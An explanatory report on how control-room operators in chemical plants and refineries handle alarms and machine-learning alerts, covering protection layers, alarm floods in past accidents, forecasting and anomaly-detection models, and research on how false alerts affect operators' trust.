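# How control-room operators use machine-learning alerts in industrial plants

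## What do control-room operators do when a plant leaves normal running?

Chemical plants, refineries and power stations run mostly under automatic control. A few console operators, or simply operators, monitor and control a plant or one of its units from a control room. They spend much of a shift watching trends and making small adjustments. Their work changes in an abnormal situation, which is a disturbance that the ordinary control system cannot correct without human intervention.

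Operators receive two kinds of warning, alarms and alerts. An alarm signals that a process variable, such as a pressure or a level, has crossed a set limit and that the operator must act in time. An alert is an early warning from a model, often one trained on past sensor data to recognize normal running. It means that the plant is departing from normal or that an alarm or failure is likely, and it may need no action. An alert's usefulness depends on how well operators manage with alarms alone and how many minutes they have to act.

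### The layers around a distillation column

A distillation column is a tall vessel that separates a liquid mixture by boiling point. A heater boils the liquid at the bottom, vapour rises, and condensers at the top cool it back into liquid. A drum collects this liquid, and pumps return part of it to the column (the reflux) and send the rest on. *Determination of Alarm Safety Response Time* (Akintoye and Harrow, 2016) works through one such column in the design of a para-xylene plant. The column normally runs at 0.6 bar above atmospheric pressure (0.6 barg), and its design limit is 5.3 barg. If the heater keeps supplying heat while vapour cannot leave at the top, the pressure climbs towards that limit.

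The plant has several layers of protection. First, an automatic controller compares the measured pressure with a target, called the set point, and moves a valve to reduce the difference. If that fails, an alarm sounds and the operator acts. If the pressure still reaches 0.9 barg, the safety instrumented system trips the column. A trip is a rapid stop of equipment or a whole plant. The safety instrumented system has its own sensors, logic and valves, separate from ordinary control. Beyond that, mechanical relief valves open under the pressure itself and usually send the contents to a flare, and walls and drains contain what escapes.

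| Layer | What the operator sees | What the operator can change |
|---|---|---|
| Automatic control | Pressure, set point and valve position | The set point, or the valve itself with the controller in manual |
| Alarm | A sound, a flashing message, a priority | Can acknowledge the alarm or, at some sites, hide it for a time; should not change its limit |
| Operator action | Trends, other readings, cameras, reports from colleagues outside | Heat, feed, cooling and reflux; whether to stop |
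| Safety instrumented system | That a trip has happened, and usually what set it off | Can start a trip by hand; cannot ordinarily move the trip point |
| Relief and containment | Flow to the flare, gas detectors | Very little, apart from calling out the emergency response |

Operators' responses to alarms have commercial as well as protective value. The Energy Institute's *Guidance for optimising operator plant situational awareness by rationalising control room alarms* (2016) points out that a successful response avoids a trip, the often lengthy restart that would follow, and a demand on the trip system. Some hazards have no automatic trip behind the alarm, so the operator is the last line of defence.

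Britain's safety regulator, the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), treats the operator as one part of a chain that also includes the sensor, the device that sounds the alarm and the valve or pump that carries out the correction. Under HSE's *Operator Response within Instrumented Safety Functions*, a plant may claim that an ordinary safety alarm cuts the risk of a major accident by a factor of up to ten, which allows the whole chain to fail once in every ten times it is needed. If the plant claims a larger reduction, the alarm, including the operator's response, falls under the stricter standard for safety instrumented systems.

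The layers can also fail together. Akintoye and Harrow cite the Buncefield oil depot in England, where a faulty level sensor kept the high-level alarm from reaching the operator. The independent switch that should have stopped the flow also failed, and the tank overflowed and exploded.

Before predictive models arrived, alarm engineers already used the word "alert" in a wider sense. The Energy Institute gives the example of a notice that a vessel has reached the temperature at which production can begin. Under its guidance, ignoring an alert should never lead to a demand on a safety system without an alarm sounding first, and this rule also applies to model alerts. On the column, a model that flags an odd pattern at 0.65 barg therefore supplements the pressure alarm but does not replace it, whatever legal standing the alert may have.

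### From noticing to checking

Suppose the condensers begin to lose cooling. Less vapour turns to liquid, the pressure starts to rise, and the controller opens a valve to let more gas out. For a while the pressure hardly moves, and the only sign of trouble is that the valve is further open than usual. Once the valve is fully open, the pressure climbs until the high-pressure alarm sounds.

Operators have to notice that the plant has left normal running, and an alarm doesn't guarantee that they will. According to the Energy Institute, operators may be slow to attend to an alarm if they have recently seen it go off without cause or believe that the part of the plant it covers is offline.

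The operator then looks for the cause. A high pressure reading could mean lost cooling, too much heat, a shut valve or a bad gauge. The operator compares the pressure with the temperature after the condensers and the level in the reflux drum, and perhaps asks a colleague outside to check the cooling-water pumps. These checks build situation awareness, the operator's grasp of what the plant is doing, why, and what it will do next. Experienced operators reach it faster by matching what they see to upsets they remember. The Energy Institute considers this matching a strength, but dangerous to depend on, because people tend to look for evidence that fits their first diagnosis and discard the rest.

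The operator then acts, for example by starting a standby pump, turning down the heater or cutting the feed. If none of that works, the column has to stop, through either a normal shutdown or a trip. A normal shutdown follows the plant's ordinary written procedure, bringing down feed and heat in a set order. A trip, which the operator can start with an emergency command, cuts the heat at once and leaves the column's contents inside. With either method, stopping and restarting the column carry their own hazards.

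Last, the operator checks that the valve moved and that the pressure trend has reversed. Published models of alarm response tend to treat this check as part of the action. *The Psychology Behind Alarm Response*, by the consultancy Human Reliability, has four stages: identify the signal, diagnose the cause, plan a response, and execute it. Akintoye and Harrow use "Detect-Understand-Decide-Act". Checking should be a separate step, because sending a command from the screen doesn't prove that the valve moved or that the pressure changed.

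### How much time the operator has

Process safety time is the time from a fault to a hazardous event if nothing intervenes. EEMUA's *Process Safety Time*, a glossary entry from the Engineering Equipment and Materials Users Association, takes the definition from the international standard IEC 61508 and starts the clock at the failure in the process or its control system. Akintoye and Harrow estimate it with a simple formula, though theirs starts the clock later, at the alarm:

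process safety time = (value at the hazardous event − value at the alarm set point) ÷ rate of change

The column's most urgent pressure alarm and its trip both occur at 0.9 barg, 4.4 bar below the design limit of 5.3 barg. EEMUA's guidance, as the researchers cite it, recommends allowing the operator at least 20 to 30 minutes to respond to an alarm that counts as a safety layer. To leave even 20 minutes, the pressure could rise by no more than 0.22 bar a minute. When the researchers shut the valve on the overhead line in a dynamic simulation, the pressure reached the design limit well before the recommended minimum time had passed. The two other faults they reported, an overheating compressor outlet and a draining column base, also reached their limits well before then. They concluded that an alarm could not count as an effective safety layer for any of the three faults.

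The difference over when the clock starts matters because the operator can use only part of the process safety time. On Kenexis' *Functional Safety Podcast* (2025), a member of the committee for IEC 61511, the process-industry standard, complains that people often use that term wrongly and describes work on a new one for the time that equipment may take to respond. The full period from the fault has three parts. Before the alarm, the operator may not know that anything is wrong. After the last useful moment for action, the plant still needs time to respond to the correction, since a column does not cool the instant someone turns down the heater. The operator can act only in the part between, which EEMUA's *Operator Response Time* defines as running from the sounding of the alarm to the point when action is required. The operator has to notice the alarm, diagnose the problem and decide what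 to do within that time, so the response must take much less than the process safety time.

Avoiding the trip is harder still. The trip point is only 0.3 bar from normal pressure. At a steady 0.22 bar a minute, which is slower than the simulated average, the column's pressure would reach it in under a minute and a half. No operator will diagnose a shut valve in that time, and the safety instrumented system exists for such cases.

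A condenser that fouls over several weeks departs from normal long before the first alarm, and an alert can let operators use some of that time to respond. A valve that slams shut leaves them hardly any time. The time between an alert and the alarm, trip or failure it predicts is called lead time.

### Alarm floods

So far the operator has had one alarm to deal with, but serious upsets usually produce more than one. An alarm flood is a period in which alarms arrive faster than an operator can deal with them. The standard example comes from the explosion at the Texaco refinery at Milford Haven, in Wales, on 24 July 1994.

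HSE's *The explosion and fires at the Texaco Refinery, Milford Haven* reports that a severe electrical storm disturbed several units on a Sunday morning. Staff shut down all the units of the Pembroke Cracking Company except the fluidised catalytic cracker, which breaks heavy oil into lighter products. Pumps kept sending flammable liquid into a vessel whose outlet valve had stuck shut, although the control system showed the valve as open. The vessel filled, and liquid escaped through the relief system into a flare line that was not designed to carry it. An outlet pipe broke and released about 20 tonnes of hydrocarbons. They reached an ignition source some 110 metres away and exploded, about five hours after the trouble began.

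HSE's *Why is alarm management an issue?* describes staff facing a barrage of alarms for those five hours. The usually cited figure is 275 alarms for two operators in the last 10.7 minutes. HSE's accident summary gives no count, but it lists an excessive number of alarms among the failures, along with screens that gave no overview of the process and attempts to keep the unit running when it should have been shut down.

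On average, an alarm came every 2.3 seconds. *Achieving Effective Alarm System Performance* (2005), a benchmarking paper from the Abnormal Situation Management Consortium, an industry research group, cites earlier work suggesting that an operator needs about a minute per alarm during a burst. At that rate, one person would have needed more than four and a half hours to deal with the last 275 alarms. A list like that may contain the one reading that reveals the stuck valve, but operators don't have time to look for it.

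The speed at which alarms arrive seems to cause operators more trouble than the proportion that are unimportant. In *Sorting the Wheat from the Chaff*, Stanton varied both in an alarm-detection experiment. Important alarms made up 2, 6 or 10 per cent of the total, and alarms appeared every one, four or eight seconds. The pace affected how well people picked out the important alarms, but their share of the total had no effect. Detecting a target in a list is much simpler than running a refinery, so the result applies to noticing alarms and doesn't settle whether the same is true of diagnosing faults.

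Nearly three decades after Milford Haven, much the same thing happened at the BP-Husky refinery near Toledo, Ohio, where a release of naphtha, a light petroleum liquid, caught fire on 20 September 2022 and killed two employees. The U.S. Chemical Safety Board, which investigates chemical accidents, counted more than 3,700 alarms in the preceding 12 hours. Its full report, *Fatal Naphtha Release and Fire at BP-Husky Toledo Refinery* (2024), gives 765 for the last 75 minutes, nearly half of them from six repeating alarms. The most frequent, which sounded 22 times in one minute, was for high flow into the drum that was filling with naphtha, so it might have shown the operators where the liquid was coming from. The investigators found no evidence that anyone in the control room acted on it.

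### Guideline rates, and what plants record

EEMUA's Publication 191 is the usual yardstick. The Energy Institute summarises its benchmarks for a single operator:

| Condition | Alarm rate | Judgement |
|---|---|---|
| Steady running, average | Less than 1 in 10 minutes | Very likely to be acceptable |
| | 1 in 5 minutes | Manageable |
| | More than 1 a minute | Very likely to be unacceptable |
| After an upset | Under 10 in 10 minutes | Should be manageable |
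| | 20 to 100 in 10 minutes | Hard to cope with |
| | Over 100 in 10 minutes | Excessive; the operator is likely to abandon the alarm system |

IChemE's *Lead process safety metrics alarm rationalisation* defines an alarm flood as beginning when there are more than ten alarms in ten minutes and ending when the rate drops below five in ten minutes. These benchmarks predate the fourth edition of EEMUA's guide, *Alarm Systems* (2024). *Alarm Management by Numbers*, hosted by the control-system vendor Emerson, describes the published targets as a reasonable starting point and calls for more human-factors research to validate them.

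Averages can hide an alarm flood. The American standard, ISA 18.2, recommends that an alarm system spend less than about 1 per cent of its time in flood, measured over at least 30 days. The U.S. Chemical Safety Board points out that 1 per cent of a month is 7.2 hours, so a site can meet the target even if floods overwhelm one operator for most of a shift. The Toledo refinery met the monthly targets for most of 2022, but in the last 75 minutes before the fire its alarms averaged about 102 per ten minutes, in the worst of EEMUA's bands. The Board asked the standard's publisher to add targets for single floods. Its *Status Change Summary* records that the refinery, now under the Ohio Refining Company, has begun to track floods daily as well as monthly.

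Few studies cover many plants at once, and most are old. Chemical Processing's *How Many Alarms Can an Operator Handle?* reports a study by the Abnormal Situation Management Consortium of 37 consoles, which averaged 2.3 alarms per ten minutes in normal operation, with a median of 1.77. These rates are close to EEMUA's "manageable" level but above its "acceptable" level. An HSE study found five per ten minutes. Recent figures on a comparable scale come from shipping. Lloyd's Register's *How the maritime industry can address alarm fatigue* draws on more than 2,000 days of data from 11 ships and finds peak rates far higher than people can take in. Lloyd's Register judged the ships against the same process-industry standards, although ships differ from refineries.

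A model's alerts add to all this. The Energy Institute warns that careless use of alerts can add to alarm flooding, and it summarises guidance that plants should suppress alerts in abnormal situations. That makes sense for a notice that a vessel is warm enough, but it means a predictive alert has to reach operators and convince them in the short time before the situation becomes abnormal.

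## How can a model warn before an alarm sounds?

An ordinary alarm sounds when one reading crosses a fixed limit. A model can warn sooner because it also uses the reading's trend, its fit with other readings, or the plant's records of earlier trouble. Forecasts use the trend, anomaly scores use the fit with other readings, and classifiers use the records. Some newer products add a language model that explains the result in words.

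### Forecasting when a reading will reach its limit

Suppose a vessel is 70 per cent full and the level is rising by 0.5 percentage points a minute. The high-level alarm sounds at 80 per cent, and the safety instrumented system trips the unit at 90. If the rise stays steady, the time left is the remaining distance divided by the rate, as in the formula for process safety time:

time to alarm = (80 − 70) ÷ 0.5 = 20 minutes

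time to trip = (90 − 70) ÷ 0.5 = 40 minutes

With only the alarm, the operator has 20 minutes before the trip. An alert at 70 per cent doubles that.

The straight-line forecast's main weakness is that it assumes the level rises steadily. If the rate grows by 0.05 points a minute every minute, the level reaches the alarm in about 12 minutes and the trip in 20. An operator relying on the forecast would expect only the alarm at 20 minutes, when the unit actually trips. The rate is also hard to measure because level readings are noisy. A slope calculated over the last minute or two fluctuates, while one calculated over half an hour responds late to a real change.

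Working models therefore use more than the slope. TotalEnergies, the French oil company, has piloted one from the control-system maker Honeywell on a delayed coker at its refinery in Port Arthur, Texas. A delayed coker uses heat to break heavy residual oil into lighter products. A dip in steam pressure there can trip a steam-driven compressor and shut the unit down. Control Global's *Honeywell AI pilot aids coker unit operations at TotalEnergies refinery* (2026) reports that the first version of the model gave limited lead time. The model improved when engineers added the pressure's rate of change, acceleration, volatility and distance from the threshold.

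A forecast can also cover what will happen if the operator intervenes. Tan, Schmidt and colleagues, most of them at the automation company ABB, trained a neural network on data from Draugen, a Norwegian oil platform. The network was meant to predict, ten minutes ahead, how a change in a pump's speed would affect the signals related to a trip. A conventional physics-based simulator runs only five to ten times faster than such a plant. If the process takes an hour to settle, the operator waits 6 to 12 minutes for each answer, which is too long to compare several possible corrections. ABB calls the test a success but gives no error figures.

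### Scoring how unusual the readings look together

When the distillation column was losing its cooling, the pressure hardly moved at first, so forecasting one reading would not have helped much. The clue was a valve further open than it should have been at that pressure and feed rate. An anomaly score detects this sort of mismatch by measuring how far current readings depart from the pattern of normal running.

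For example, the readings from two flow meters on the same pipe might normally rise and fall together, with a correlation of 0.9, where 1 would mean perfect agreement. Engineers first standardise each reading by subtracting its average and dividing by its standard deviation, a measure of how much it usually varies. A standardised reading of +1.5 or −1.5 is unremarkable, because about one in eight readings is at least that far from zero if they follow a bell curve.

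A common way to score the pair is the squared Mahalanobis distance, which Refining India (2025) gives in its general form:

D² = (x − m)ᵀ C⁻¹ (x − m)

Here x is the list of current readings, m the list of their averages, and C the covariance matrix, a table of how much each reading varies and how it moves with the others. For two standardised readings a and b with correlation r, the formula reduces to:

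D² = (a² − 2rab + b²) ÷ (1 − r²)

- When both meters read +1.5, D² = (2.25 − 4.05 + 2.25) ÷ 0.19, or about 2.4.
- When one reads +1.5 and the other −1.5, D² = (2.25 + 4.05 + 2.25) ÷ 0.19 = 45.

If the readings follow a bell curve, about three in ten normal pairs would score above 2.4, and fewer than one in a billion would score above 45. Separate limits for each meter, such as three standard deviations, would miss the disagreement because neither reading is far from its own average.

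Plants have used this idea for decades. *Adversarial Process Disturbances at a Deployable Alarm Budget* (Blakely, 2026) dates the established method to the early 1990s. In this method, principal component analysis (PCA) finds a few combinations of readings that account for most normal variation, and engineers measure how far new readings fall from them.

The autoencoder is a neural network that does a similar job without assuming straight-line relationships. One half of the network compresses the readings into a few numbers, and the other half rebuilds the readings from those numbers. Engineers train it on normal running until the rebuilt values come close to the originals. In use, the anomaly score is the reconstruction error:

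reconstruction error = average of (reading − rebuilt reading)²

Suppose the network can keep only one number for the two flow meters. After training, that number represents their shared movement. The network can use it to rebuild readings of +1.5 and +1.5 almost exactly. But the shared movement of +1.5 and −1.5 is zero, so the network rebuilds both as roughly zero and the error is about 2.25. The system raises an alert when the error passes a threshold that engineers chose beforehand. According to *Comparative Performance of Machine Learning Architectures for Fault Detection and Diagnosis* (2026), most advanced detection methods now work by reconstruction.

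An operator can't tell from an anomaly score what is wrong or how much time is left. ABB's software also highlights the readings that contribute most to the score, so the operator at least knows where to look.

### A plugged tube that tripped a compressor

The fault may be in the instrument while the process runs normally. Chakrabarti, Shukla and Mallhi (2025), in *Artificial intelligence for refinery flow transmitters*, describe a case from Reliance Industries, the Indian company where they work as engineers. The transmitters calculate flow from a pressure difference, which reaches them through thin tubes called impulse lines. If dirt or corrosion plugs these tubes, the reading drifts slowly, often without crossing a fixed limit.

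Two such transmitters measured flow through the third stage of a gas compressor. The control system averaged their readings to guard against surge, an unstable condition that occurs when too little gas flows through the machine. One tube plugged, and its transmitter's reading fell to zero while the other held steady. The average dropped, so the compressor appeared close to surge although gas was still flowing. As Refining India recounts, the anti-surge valve tried to open, but the faulty transmitter's slow and erratic response set off the compressor trip, and the plant shut down.

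The engineers built an autoencoder after the event. One or both transmitters had often been partly plugged, so training on all the data could have led the model to treat partial plugging as normal. The engineers instead used data from a steady period just after technicians had flushed the tubes, covering a range of flows.

In the old records, the two transmitters' readings had begun to diverge sharply about ten days before the trip. Refining India reports that, according to the company, the model can warn up to 14 days before an extreme anomaly or potential failure. With that alert, an operator would have had time to get the tube flushed and a reason to doubt the flow reading in the meantime.

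After the trip and the first cleaning, the score rose again and technicians flushed the tubes a second time. The engineers credit the model with averting another shutdown. But they describe the episode as part of offline tests on recorded data, so it is unclear whether the score prompted the second flushing.

The model later went into service, running every 30 minutes. A month afterwards, a different compressor tripped and flow through the monitored one fell sharply, but the score stayed normal. This was correct, because both transmitters were working. Refining India presents the result as proof that ordinary disturbances do not cause false alerts, but one upset is weak evidence for that. Reliance has since extended the approach to more than 50 transmitters. The alerts go out by email, which is fast enough when the warning comes days ahead.

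### Learning from past alarms and failures

A classifier needs past examples of the event it is meant to predict. Engineers label past records by whether the event followed, then train a model to tell the two groups apart. For each new record, the model estimates the probability that the event will follow, and an alert appears if that probability exceeds a threshold.

Tamascelli, Scarponi and colleagues (2021) tried this in *A Data-driven Approach to Improve Control Room Operators' Response*, using 26,473 alarm records from an ammonia plant. They wanted to predict when an operator would acknowledge an alarm and then get another from the same source within 30 minutes, which might mean the first response hadn't worked. This happened only 119 times in the records. They trained a model on two-thirds of the records and tested it on the remaining 8,824, which contained 41 of these events.

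The model was right 99.5 per cent of the time but caught only 2 of the 41 real events. A model that never predicted an event would have been about as accurate, because events were so rare. Two other measures are more useful. Recall is the share of real events that the model catches, here 4.9 per cent. Positive predictive value, which data scientists call precision, is the share of alerts that are right, here 50 per cent.

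The researchers then lowered the threshold from a probability of 0.5 to 0.012. Recall rose to 90 per cent and positive predictive value fell to 34 per cent. The model now flagged about 110 records, roughly 37 correctly and 73 wrongly. More false alerts may be acceptable if the model catches more cases of a rare and serious event. But the researchers chose the new threshold using the test records, so the model would probably do worse on new ones. Most of the alarms also came from the period around a power failure that forced an emergency shutdown. The study did not run the model live, and its ability to help operators remains untested.

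Published lead times depend on how researchers measure them. *A Transferable Autologistic Model for Predicting Rare Failures in Heterogeneous Equipment* (2026) counts a failure as detected only if the alert stays on without a break until the failure happens, and measures lead time from the start of that alert. Missed failures have no lead time and do not lower the average, so a model with poor recall can still have a long average lead time.

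Some classifiers give no lead time. *A Digital Pheromone-Based Approach for In-Control/Out-of-Control Classification* (2025) describes a factory that wanted warning of imminent trouble. The researchers cautioned that a model that can tell good running from bad may not be able to predict the change from one to the other.

| Kind of alert | What engineers need | What the operator learns | What limits the lead time |
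|---|---|---|---|
| Forecast | A trend and a known limit | Which limit is at risk, and roughly when | How long the trend stays predictable: 10 to 18 minutes for steam pressure at Port Arthur |
| Anomaly score | Records of normal running | That some readings no longer fit together | How slowly the fault develops: up to 14 days for the plugged tube |
| Classifier | Labelled examples of the event | How likely that event is | The period chosen for the labels: 30 minutes for repeat alarms at the ammonia plant |

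### What language models add

Language models, the technology behind chat assistants, can put an alert into words and link it to the plant's documents. *An AI-Driven Thermal-Fluid Testbed for Advanced Small Modular Reactors* (2025) describes a laboratory rig connected to OpenAI's GPT-4o. Software turned the sensor values into written descriptions for GPT-4o to analyze. GPT-4o quoted the figures correctly and flagged readings that made no physical sense, such as a negative flow.

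Searching old records may be more useful during an unfamiliar upset. ABB's system lets operators mark part of a trend and look for similar episodes, or ask about past incidents in ordinary language. In the Draugen tests, the system helped operators trace repeated pump trips to low suction pressure.

A model can also infer the wrong causes from past records, because an operator who moves a valve just after an alarm may be dealing with something elsewhere in the plant. Honeywell and the oil company Chevron analysed years of alarms and operator actions to offer guidance when an alarm recurs. A Chevron engineer, quoted in Control Global's *Chevron digitalizes operator knowledge*, said machine learning alone produced "a lot of hallucinations", or false answers. The companies added a map of how equipment, controls and safety procedures connect, and a person now approves each piece of guidance before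 operators see it.

Separate models can produce the prediction and the explanation. In *Large reasoning models for abnormal situation management in safety-critical industrial processes* (2026), the language model can call a simulation that calculates the time to a trip under a proposed action. That time is only as accurate as the simulation, however fluent the explanation, and its accuracy matters more once such a system recommends or takes actions.

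### Why the models fail

Well-run plants record few serious failures, so classifiers have few examples of them to learn from. Researchers outside the companies have even fewer. *Batch Distillation Data for Developing Machine Learning Anomaly Detection Methods* (2025) notes that chemical companies hold plenty of operating data that academics cannot get. Many studies instead use the Tennessee Eastman process, a simulated chemical plant published in 1993. Its data are much tidier than a real plant's.

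Blakely compared 11 detectors on that simulation and on a real test loop that circulates liquid sodium. He added the same kinds of artificial disturbance to recorded data from both, and set each detector to flag no more than 0.1 per cent of normal samples. On a disturbance that imitated a drifting sensor, the better of two neural networks flagged all the affected samples in the simulation but 10 per cent on the real loop. The best of the older statistical methods flagged nearly all of them in both. But on an artificial oscillation in flow, even those methods flagged 100 per cent of the affected samples in the simulation and only 6 per cent on the real loop.

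The disturbances imitated cyberattacks and Blakely did not tune the detectors for either process, so his figures don't measure how well a tuned product would catch ordinary faults. The two processes also differed in ways other than one being real and the other simulated. Still, the figures show that a detection rate from a simulator is a poor guide to the rate at a plant. Blakely also cites a benchmark by Hartung and colleagues in which thirty methods scored far lower on two real pilot plants than published simulator results would suggest.

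A plant's normal operation can change when it switches products, cuts its load or takes a different feed, so a pattern that was normal last week may now be unusual. *Product-Aware Deep Autoencoders for Robust Process Monitoring in Multi-Product Cyber-Physical Systems* (2026) describes two opposite errors. A model trained in one mode may raise false alerts when the plant moves to another. If engineers train one model on every mode, the range it treats as normal can become so broad that it misses early faults.

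Large planned changes may also hide small faults. *Topological Data Analysis for High-Dimensional Dynamic Process Monitoring* (2026) describes a test of PCA and an autoencoder on data from an olefins plant, which makes basic ingredients for plastics. Both scores rose most during a shutdown and start-up, and responded much less to minor instabilities. Operators already know when the plant is shutting down, but a warning about the instabilities could have helped them.

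As pumps wear, exchangers foul and technicians replace sensors, a plant gradually drifts away from the conditions in the model's training data. *Proactive Statistical Process Control Using AI* (2025), which forecasts readings in semiconductor manufacturing, warns that fixed limits can then produce both false alarms and missed detections, and that forecasts may become less accurate after changes absent from the training data. Retraining helps if the new data come from healthy operation, but a model retrained on data from a period of gradual fouling may treat the fouling as normal.

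Sensor faults can hide real problems as well as imitate them. If a level gauge sticks, a forecast based on it won't show the level rising. One of Blakely's detectors scored how quickly readings changed, and it gave frozen sensors lower anomaly scores than healthy ones, because a healthy sensor always shows a little noise. PCA, which compares the values of the readings with normal, separated the same frozen sensors from normal data almost perfectly, so a plant that relies on one method can miss faults that another would catch.

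Every threshold also produces false alerts. A detector that checks the plant every 30 seconds makes 2,880 decisions a day. Blakely calculates that a false-positive rate of 0.1 per cent would give about three false alerts a day, and 1 per cent about 29. More frequent checks and more models both add to the total. Fifty models that each run every 30 minutes together make 2,400 decisions a day, so at the 0.1 per cent rate they would also produce two or three false alerts. Operators who see too many false alerts may begin to discount the true ones.

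### What companies report from control rooms

Honeywell put its Experion Operations Assistant on general sale in March 2026, after pilots with partners including Chevron and TotalEnergies (Honeywell, 2026). The company says the assistant made predictions an average of 5 to 10 minutes before alarms. Honeywell's brochure *Experion Operations Assistant* shows predicted events on a timeline at the operator's ordinary console, beside scheduled work. For the rising level, such a prediction would add 5 to 10 minutes to the 20 between alarm and trip, which is useful but far short of doubling the time.

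The fullest public account is from Port Arthur. By November 2025 the steam model had predicted five pressure dips, an average of 12 minutes ahead, according to Control Global's *Honeywell’s predictive AI proves itself at TotalEnergies* (2025). The warnings let operators cut steam to less important equipment and keep the compressor running. TotalEnergies wanted 15 to 25 minutes of warning and thought weather data might help. By June 2026 the company reported 10 to 18 minutes, and operators had acted on at least two of the alerts.

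Two models in the same pilot were less successful. One, for the coke drums, which fill and empty in turn, reached 75 per cent accuracy, but TotalEnergies dropped it because the timing of a switch also depended on conditions the model did not include. The other, for cleaning coke out of heater tubes, also reached about 75 per cent. The company considers it promising for planning, though as of late 2025 the model had been through only one cleaning.

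Honeywell and TotalEnergies have not published the steam model's false-alert rate or the number of dips it missed, and no independent evaluation appears to be available. Control Global reports that accuracy "increased by 85%", which could mean that it reached 85 per cent or rose by 85 per cent. The model's five successful warnings are also hard to judge without knowing how many it gave in total, since five out of six would be far more reliable than five out of sixty. The available detail on Chevron covers guidance on alarms that have already sounded, so it doesn't show how reliable early warnings are.

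Other suppliers disclose less. The start-up ControlRooms says its software is live at more than 30 plants and filters out false positives, but its announcement, in Chemical Online's *ControlRooms Unveils First Agentic Troubleshooting System For Chemical & Energy Operations*, contains no error rates. Automation World's *Emerson Expands Ovation AI Portfolio with New Intelligent Agents* (2026) reports that Emerson offers AI agents for power stations and waterworks and says they help operators resolve problems faster. Honeywell has built its assistant into Experion Cognition, a platform that can also make some decisions automatically. Its announcement described a proof of concept at Borouge International's petrochemical complex in Ruwais, United Arab Emirates. SME Channels' *Honeywell Unveils AI-Powered Experion Cognition* repeats the figure of 5 to 10 minutes for the new platform, again without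 giving the number of wrong predictions.

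## How does the share of false alerts change operators' responses?

The share of a model's alerts that are false can matter as much to an operator as the number of upsets the model catches. Real warning signs are so rare that even a tiny error rate on normal readings can produce more false alerts than true ones.

### A year of hourly checks

A hypothetical model checks a unit once an hour, or 8,760 times a year. In ten of those hours, the readings contain a precursor, an early sign of a coming upset. The model detects 90 per cent of precursors and raises a false alert in 1 per cent of normal hours.

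- True alerts: 10 × 0.90 = 9
- False alerts: 8,750 × 0.01 = 87.5, or about 88
- Positive predictive value: 9 ÷ (9 + 87.5) = about 9 per cent

The model is right in 99 per cent of all hours, but about nine in ten of its alerts are false because the base rate, the share of checks that contain a real event, is only about 0.11 per cent. If the same model monitored a unit with 100 precursors a year, it would give 90 true alerts and about 87 false ones, so roughly half its alerts would be right. A plant that fixes the causes of its upsets will therefore get a larger share of false alerts, even if the model stays the same.

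Engineers can cut the false alerts by raising the threshold. Say the model now raises a false alert in only 0.1 per cent of normal hours but detects 70 per cent of precursors:

| | Lower threshold | Higher threshold |
|---|---|---|
| True alerts | 9 | 7 |
| False alerts | About 88 | About 9 |
| Share of alerts that are right | About 9% | About 44% |
| Precursors missed | 1 | 3 |

The operator now has about 16 alerts a year to deal with instead of 97, but gets no early warning of three upsets.

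### Sensitivity and threshold

Signal detection theory explains why the two columns of the table are related. It describes any detector, human or machine, by its sensitivity and its threshold. If the model's anomaly scores for normal hours form a bell curve, and its scores for precursor hours form a second one of the same width further to the right, sensitivity (d′) is the distance between the two peaks in standard deviations. Because the curves overlap, any threshold leaves some normal hours above it and some precursor hours below it.

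Sensitivity can be calculated from the two rates:

d′ = z(detection rate) − z(false-alert rate)

Here z converts a proportion into a position on a standard bell curve.

- Lower threshold: d′ = 1.28 − (−2.33) = 3.61
- Higher threshold: d′ = 0.52 − (−3.09) = 3.61

Both columns have the same sensitivity, so they can describe one model at two thresholds. Moving the threshold reduces either false alerts or misses and increases the other. To reduce both, engineers need a more sensitive model, which usually means better sensors or data.

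The best alert threshold depends on the consequences of each kind of error. According to Ugarov et al. (2026), in *Preferences for Warning Signal Quality*, designers have little guidance on setting it beyond an assumption that users weigh false alerts and misses equally. Plants seldom have reason to weigh them equally, since the consequences of a needless check and a missed upset can differ enormously.

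### Acting on alerts and trusting silence

Joachim Meyer, who studies how people use warnings, proposed that false alerts mainly reduce operators' compliance and misses mainly reduce their reliance. Compliance means acting when the system warns, and reliance means taking no precaution when it is silent.

In *Effects of Warning Validity and Proximity on Responses to Warnings*, Meyer (2001) varied how much participants could trust the warnings they received. Participants partly adjusted to the quality of the warnings but kept responding to worthless ones throughout the experiment. They found these hardest to ignore when the warning was part of the display they were judging. An alert drawn directly on a pressure trend might be similarly hard to ignore, though the experiment did not test plant displays.

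Flight simulations partly support Meyer's division. Schuler (2024), in *Navigating Imperfect Automation*, describes a 2006 experiment by Dixon and Wickens in which participants flew simulated missions while watching gauges for system failures. Some participants had an aid that raised false alerts, and others had one that missed failures. False alerts made participants worse at monitoring the gauges, while misses made them worse at their other tasks. Misses probably had this effect because people who can't trust an aid to report every failure keep checking the gauges themselves.

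Later evidence is less clear-cut. In a 2007 experiment that Schuler also describes, an aid prone to false alerts reduced both compliance and reliance, and participants steered worse than people with no aid. In *Asymmetric effects of false positive and false negative indications*, Wiczorek and Meyer found that when the perceived risk was high, false alerts led people to re-check more often, both after an alert and when there was none. False alerts can therefore take up an operator's time even when the model isn't issuing an alert.

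A small rise in misses may have as much effect as a large rise in false alerts. Schuler cites an experiment by Gérard and Manzey with a simulated chemical plant, in which lowering the share of true alerts from 90 to 70 per cent reduced unchecked compliance by roughly a quarter. Lowering the share of correct silences from 98 to 93 per cent reduced unchecked reliance by as much.

*Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect Alerting Associated With a Cockpit Display of Traffic Information* (Wickens and Colcombe, 2007) supports setting a fairly low alert threshold. Student pilots did better with a traffic alert that gave four false alerts for every miss than with one that made the two errors equally often. But the lower threshold in the hourly example gives about 88 false alerts for its single miss, so the result does little to justify that setting.

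### When an aid may be worse than none

Wickens and Dixon's 2007 review is the usual source for the claim that a poor aid is worse than no aid. According to Schuler's summary, the review used 35 data points from 20 studies to compare people using a diagnostic aid with people doing the same task without one. Performance fell as the aid became less reliable, and reliability accounted for 41 per cent of the variation. Below a reliability of about 70 per cent, people on average did worse with the aid than without it.

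The 70 per cent figure is a rough guide, because it is an average across laboratory tasks and 59 per cent of the variation had other causes. It is also easy to misapply. If reliability means the share of all judgements that are right, the model with the lower threshold scores 99 per cent, although nine in ten of its alerts are false. A plant therefore can't use overall accuracy to show that a model meets the 70 per cent mark, or conclude that a model is useless because its positive predictive value is below 70 per cent.

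### The cry-wolf effect

After many false alerts, people may respond slowly to the next one or ignore it, which researchers call the cry-wolf effect. Bliss, Gilson and Deaton (1995) studied this effect in *Human Probability Matching Behavior In Response To Alarms Of Varying Reliability*. They gave 138 undergraduates a demanding task and interrupted it with warnings, of which 25, 50 or 75 per cent were true. About nine in ten participants roughly matched their response rate to the share of true warnings. The rest tended to respond to all of the warnings or none.

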